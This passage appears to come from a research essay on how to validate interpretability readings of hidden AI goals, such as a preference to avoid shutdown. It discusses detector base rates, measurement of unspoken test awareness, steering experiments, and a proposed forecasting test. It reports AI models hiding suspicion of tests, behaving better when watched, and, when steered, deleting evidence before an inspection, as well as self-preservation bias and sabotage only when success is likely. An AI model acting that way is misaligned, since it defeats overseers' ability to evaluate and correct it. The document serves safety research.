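A positive reading would make the preference about 14 times as likely as before. That is a good reason to investigate further, but the reading would still probably be a false alarm. A negative reading would cut the chance that the preference exists to about a fifth of what it was.

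In practice, the 80% would come from models with planted goals, and nobody knows the rate for never-exercised ones. With the other two numbers unchanged, the results depend on it as follows:

| Detection rate | Chance of the goal after a positive reading | Chance of the goal after a clean reading |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 9.2% | 0.53% |
| 20% | 3.9% | 0.84% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
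| 0% | 0% | 1.05% |

If the detection rate is 5%, the reading flags models with and without the goal equally often, so neither result changes the original 1% probability that a model has the goal. If the detection rate is zero, every positive reading is a false alarm, and a clean reading raises that probability very slightly.

An inspector who doesn't know the detection rate can use its average in the formulas. If the rate is equally likely to be 80% or zero, the average is 40%. The chance of the goal is then 7.5% after a positive reading and about 0.6% after a clean one. If the company had assumed a rate of 80%, it would have expected a clean reading to reduce its risk by four-fifths, but the actual reduction would be a little over a third.

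Reducing false alarms would make a positive reading far more informative, though it would barely change what a clean reading means. If only 0.5% of models without the preference caused a false alarm, a positive reading would imply a 62% chance of the goal with the original detection rate of 80%, and a 29% chance even with a detection rate of 20%. But the false-alarm rate is also difficult to measure, and AuditBench can't be used to estimate it because it included no harmless models. To measure how often a reading wrongly reports a never-exercised goal, researchers would need models they knew had no such goal, which they can't establish from behaviour either.

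## What could confirm a finding when there is no behaviour to check?

To learn how often a reading is right, researchers have to check such readings against cases where they already know the answer. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain that this is hard even when an AI system deceives people in pursuit of a goal, which may show in its behaviour. Scoring a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers do not have the examples they need.

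Much of the difficulty is deciding why a system did something. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have wanted its owner to believe it needed the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. The same doubt applies to models with planted backdoors, because their response to a trigger may be only a reflex. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen through a good deal of questioning, so its answers were probably not lies.

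Researchers who train a known belief into a model still rely mainly on its behaviour to check that the training worked. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they lose much of that evidence.

Goals are even harder to confirm. If you know two of what an agent believes, wants and does, you can often guess the third. For example, people can usually guess what an animal wants, so they can work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both beliefs and wants are uncertain, which leaves only behaviour as evidence, and a goal that has never affected an output has produced no behaviour to examine.

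### Testing a measure of something nobody can observe

Psychologists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly. Nobody can check an anxiety questionnaire against a person's actual proneness to anxiety in the way an employer can check a typing test by watching people type. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed judging such a test by its construct validity, meaning whether its scores match what a theory of the hidden attribute predicts.

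In their example, a test's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies might find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45) and with an existing anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern would match what a theory of anxiety predicts and make ambition an unlikely explanation.

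A few of Cronbach and Meehl's rules matter for reading an AI system's goals. Successful predictions about very different things support an interpretation more than the same number about similar things. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and a researcher who then changes the theory must test the new version on fresh data. Even after many successes, researchers can adopt an interpretation but not prove it correct. Psychologists often cite these rules, but Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers follow them, so nobody knows whether many popular measures are valid.

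Cronbach and Meehl also require that at least some of the theory's predictions concern things people can observe. The claim that the company's AI software engineer would prefer to run unsupervised meets this condition, because it predicts what the engineer would do on the night of the misconfigured permission. But nobody can safely test that prediction. An inspector therefore needs other predictions, and some of the easiest to test are about how the reading itself should change between conditions.

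### Suspicions that a model never mentions

The best worked example of this approach concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers usually look for it in a model's written reasoning, but a model may suspect a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder, the tool that turns activations into text. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one transcript of this test, the model declined to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

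Nobody can check directly whether the model suspected a test, so the researchers changed the conditions in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether their measure changed accordingly. For each transcript, they gave another model the descriptions for 50 random tokens from the model's responses and asked whether any referred to a test. If at least one did, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

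They began by comparing transcripts from tests with transcripts from real use. They used the two false alarms among 50 ordinary coding transcripts to estimate a rough noise level of 4%. The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. But with only 50 coding transcripts, the true noise level could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% would be weak evidence by itself.

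They also steered the model with a vector, which they built by recording activations on a prompt that said the model was undergoing testing and subtracting the activations on a matching prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting the vector lowered it on all six evaluations they tried. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the autoencoder reads the same activations that the steering changes. If someone adds the idea of a test to an activation, an accurate description of that activation should mention tests, whether or not the model has become more suspicious.

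The third manipulation avoids this problem because it changes only the prompt. The researchers had Claude rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

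Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the measure moves in the right direction but is not calibrated. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. One reason is that the figure depends on how many tokens they sample. If each description has an independent chance *r* of mentioning a test, the chance that at least one of *n* descriptions does so is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

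If *r* is 1%, this is 39% with 50 tokens and 63% with 100. The measure can also be too low. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model expressed in words, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed the passage where the model stated its suspicion.

A measure can pass tests like these and still be unreliable about a single case. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen to put the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They used the sign as a label for each conversation and tried to predict it from earlier activations with probes, activation oracles, and the Jacobian Lens, which estimates the words an activation is pushing the model towards. They didn't test natural language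 autoencoders. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best version of each tool had a median score between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and all three were near chance on one of the sets.

A direction in the activations can control a state and still be useless for detecting it. On a set of real user conversations, steering along one direction towards evaluation raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way cut it to 0.9%. But as a probe on the same set, that direction scored 0.48.

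The labels are also imperfect, because the model used the sign mainly for exam-like questions and almost never in agent tasks, even when the prompt said it was being evaluated. These results still matter for anyone inspecting the software engineer, because the company needs a verdict on one model, which a trend across many transcripts would not provide.

### The same manipulations for a goal

Researchers could check a measure of a model's preference for staying switched on by comparing models whose training should have made that preference stronger or weaker. This would take the place of comparing test results with real use. Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check on a scale of attitudes towards the church, which its makers gave to churchgoers and to people who didn't attend. Some overlap was expected because attendance isn't the same as attitude, but if the groups' scores hadn't differed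 at all, there would have been serious doubt about the scale. Researchers could train two groups of agents on the same work and reward only one group for staying switched on. If the measure gave both groups the same score, they would have reason to distrust it.

In a steering test, an inspector would strengthen the supposed preference and check whether anything besides the reading changed. For example, the model's everyday choices might shift towards options that kept it running a little longer. If only the reading changed, the inspector would have learned very little.

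Researchers could write prompts that vary how well an option serves the goal while keeping the subject the same. If the goal is to avoid shutdown, the reading should be higher when an engineer offers to keep the model running for another year than for another hour. It should drop if the offer applies to another company's model or to a machine in a novel, since a measure that stayed high would probably be detecting the subject of shutdown rather than the goal.

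Evaluation awareness is easier to check than a standing preference because it changes from prompt to prompt, and researchers know which prompts are tests. Editing a prompt changes the options a model is offered but not its standing preferences, so these edits can test whether the reading tracks how much the model values each option, but not why it values them. An engineer that wanted to keep running might rate an extra year of running time above an extra hour, but so might one that only wanted to finish its work. To tell these motives apart, the inspector would need cases where they lead to different ratings, such as an offer to keep running after all the work is done.

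### Making the behaviour appear

A developer could try to bring out the behaviour that a finding predicts. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, suppressing the suspicion might show what it would otherwise do. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports an attempt to do this on 100 scenarios that gave the model a chance to misbehave. Without suppression, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them and never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed several directions connected with tests or fake situations, one at a time. Suppressing some directions produced no misbehaviour. Suppressing most of the others produced it in 1% to 5% of scenarios, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%.

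In one scenario, the model plays an assistant that has been leaking its company's techniques to students. An inspection is coming, and a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence without leaving a record. The model normally refused to do this. With one of the directions suppressed, it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

The steering may have revealed a hidden willingness to destroy evidence, but it may also have created the behaviour. Anthropic suggests that the model may have slipped into taking every action the scenario offered without thinking about the ethics, or that the steering may have impaired its reasoning. Suppressing ten random features of similar strength produced no misbehaviour, so disruption alone doesn't easily explain the result. But suspecting a test might also remind a model of its principles, in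 which case the steering would have removed that reminder rather than uncovered a goal. In longer audits with the same kind of steering, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading situations, and did not start pursuing bad aims of its own.

Researchers can partly check without steering whether the steered behaviour is related to the model's normal conduct. Using an earlier version of the model, the researchers found that the natural activity of the same features only weakly predicted which responses would be bad when the model didn't mention a test. The effect of steering also varied by scenario, and in a set about financial crimes the model never misbehaved, whatever they suppressed.

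Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested doesn't always change its behaviour. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that doing so left the measured bias of one Llama-based model almost unchanged, while steering towards awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. This suggests that suspecting a test can make a model look better, but there may have been little awareness to suppress, since words about being tested appeared in only 0.8% of the model's unsteered responses. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* could check its steering more directly, because its model had learned in training to behave differently in tests and in real use. Nobody knows how the software engineer would behave with an unguarded server, so there is no known behaviour to compare with the results of steering.

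A staged opportunity doesn't alter the model's activations, but it works only if the model believes it is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that models couldn't reliably tell real deployment tasks from the same tasks run through its testing software, but the scenarios it generated to test safety were still somewhat recognisable as tests. Three Claude models committed no sabotage in these scenarios. The institute cautions that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when it is confident of success.

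Testers have repeatedly had trouble interpreting a model's behaviour because the model may have recognised the test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tests AI models, could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception were partly due to its awareness of being tested. Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged chances to commit blackmail, attempt murder and frame somebody for a crime. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic explains that the model recognised the scenarios too often for the company to trust that the results represented real situations of that kind.

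Adding realistic details may not keep a model from recognising a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* finds that awareness depends on how plausible the task is and not on how realistic the scenario looks. Convincing server logs might therefore do little to hide how odd it is for a company to leave its AI engineer in control of everything for a night. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to add a certain kind of note to their code more often in tests than in real use. After they removed every detected mention of a test from one model's reasoning, it still added the notes more often in tests, by 7 percentage points. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points.

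A model that misbehaves in a staged scenario gives developers something to investigate, but it may only be role-playing. Smith and colleagues describe a widely used honesty test that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel and described its own posture. When the team asked it who had probably written prompts from this test, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

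### Training data and agreement between methods

A reading sometimes implies something about the training data, which researchers can check without running the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the early Claude Opus 4.6 model's Russian replies to faulty training examples this way. They had also checked the reading in other ways. When they changed "vodka" to "champagne" in one message, the model still answered in Russian. In five conversations that each switched to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

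The discovery was convincing because the prediction was so specific. English prompts paired with untranslated foreign replies are an odd thing to find in training data unless the hypothesis is right. In general, finding the predicted examples multiplies the odds in favour of a reading by

*P*(find them | reading right) / *P*(find them | reading wrong).

If the two probabilities were 90% and 1%, the odds would rise ninetyfold. But suppose an inspector's reading suggests that the software engineer wants to avoid shutdown, and the inspector then finds stories in its training data about machines that resist their makers. Almost any language model has trained on such stories, so both probabilities are close to 1 and the discovery adds almost nothing. A reading that pointed to something rarer, such as a faulty grader that had rewarded the engineer for disabling a monitor, would be worth checking.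 Even then, the training record would only show where a preference could have come from, and the inspector would still have to establish that the model had it.

Inspectors can also ask whether several methods agree. In the earlier example of a preference found in 1% of models, one positive reading gave only a 14% chance that the preference was real. If two methods are each as accurate as the one in that example and make their errors independently, two positive readings raise this to 72%. But if their errors have a correlation *ρ*, and *f* is the false-alarm rate of each method (5% in the example), both will be wrong about a harmless model with probability

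*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*).

With *ρ* at 0.5, the chance of two false positives is about 2.6% instead of 0.25%. If the successful detections are correlated to the same degree, two positive readings give only a 22% chance that the preference is real.

Methods that read the same activations can easily share errors. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' puzzle sets, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word predicted the model's § sign with a score of 0.97. Any tool that could detect the first word would have seemed very accurate, and several such tools would have agreed with one another without detecting any awareness. Similarly, methods that look for a wish to keep running might all detect a response to the subject of shutdown instead. Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons, as searching the training data and reading activations probably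 would.

### A test with withheld options

Smith and colleagues suggest a way to score a lie detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally skilled players of a game that rewards lying should each win half the time. If one receives the detector and starts to win more often, the detector must be providing useful information. It should be possible to score a reading of a system's goals in a similar way, by whether it helps somebody predict what the system will do with an option it has never had.

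Researchers could run such a test by training many language-model agents on the same kind of software work, but with different random starts and somewhat different rewards, so that the agents developed different leanings. None of the agents would have certain harmless options during training, which might include a command to extend their own time limit without asking or to hand an unpleasant task to a different agent. The researchers would mask these commands and calculate every update from the masked probabilities, because the experiments on forbidden moves in games showed that training can otherwise shape an action that the agent never takes.

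Before the agents received the options, a team of auditors would forecast how likely each agent was to use them. The auditors could read the weights and record activations while an agent processed a description of an option. They could not see anything the agent wrote or its next-token probabilities, because those would already be behaviour. A rival team would make forecasts from the agents' complete logs, and could give the agents any further task that didn't involve the withheld options. A third team could interview the agents about what they would do. That would break the strict condition that the goal has affected no output, but it would show whether reading the internals predicted the agents' choices better than asking them did.

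All the teams would seal their forecasts and a description of their methods, so that nobody could adjust a theory to fit the results. The researchers would then add the commands to the agents' ordinary work without drawing attention to them. Because the options are harmless, the researchers could make them real instead of staging them. For example, an agent that extended its time limit would get more time.

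To score a forecast, let *p* be the predicted probability that an agent uses the option, and let *o* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The team's score is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the agent uses the option and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The question is whether the auditors beat the team that used past behaviour. Beating 0.25 would not be enough, because the logs might already make the answer obvious.

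The clearest evidence would come from agents with matching records. Before the forecasts, the researchers could pair agents whose past behaviour they could not tell apart. The auditors would then say which agent in each pair was more likely to use the option, and only pairs in which one agent later used it and the other did not would count. With 40 such pairs, someone who relied on the logs would get about 20 right on average, and would get 26 or more by luck only about 4% of the time. If the auditors reliably did better than chance, the internals must have held information about an untried option that the record did not.

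To check their tools, the auditors would also have to forecast choices between familiar options. If those forecasts failed too, the tools would be at fault. If only the forecasts about the withheld options failed, the tools might not extend to new cases, or the agents might form such preferences only when they encounter the option. The second explanation would be a problem for any attempt to read goals in advance.

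Success with one option would not show much about others. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire on occupational interests. Its author found that most students who scored high for engineering were working as engineers 19 years later. Cronbach and Meehl thought this gave only a weak reason to trust the questionnaire's other scores, because interest in engineering might settle early and interest in art might not. But if thirty different scores had all predicted careers as expected, it would be unreasonable to have no confidence in the thirty-first. The withheld-option test would need many options of different kinds, including some that gave agents more power than they had ever had within a sealed test system.

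Even then, a capable model would have far more to gain from lasting control over its own servers than from any harmless option, and might think about that choice in a way the harmless options had never prompted. It might also know that people inspect its activations, which the small agents in the experiment would have no reason to consider. Cronbach and Meehl point out that scientists use the word "temperature" for both the sun and a gas in a laboratory, although they measure the two in completely different ways, because a well-tested theory connects them. No comparable theory connects an agent's preference for a longer time limit with what it would do if it could shut its operators out permanently.
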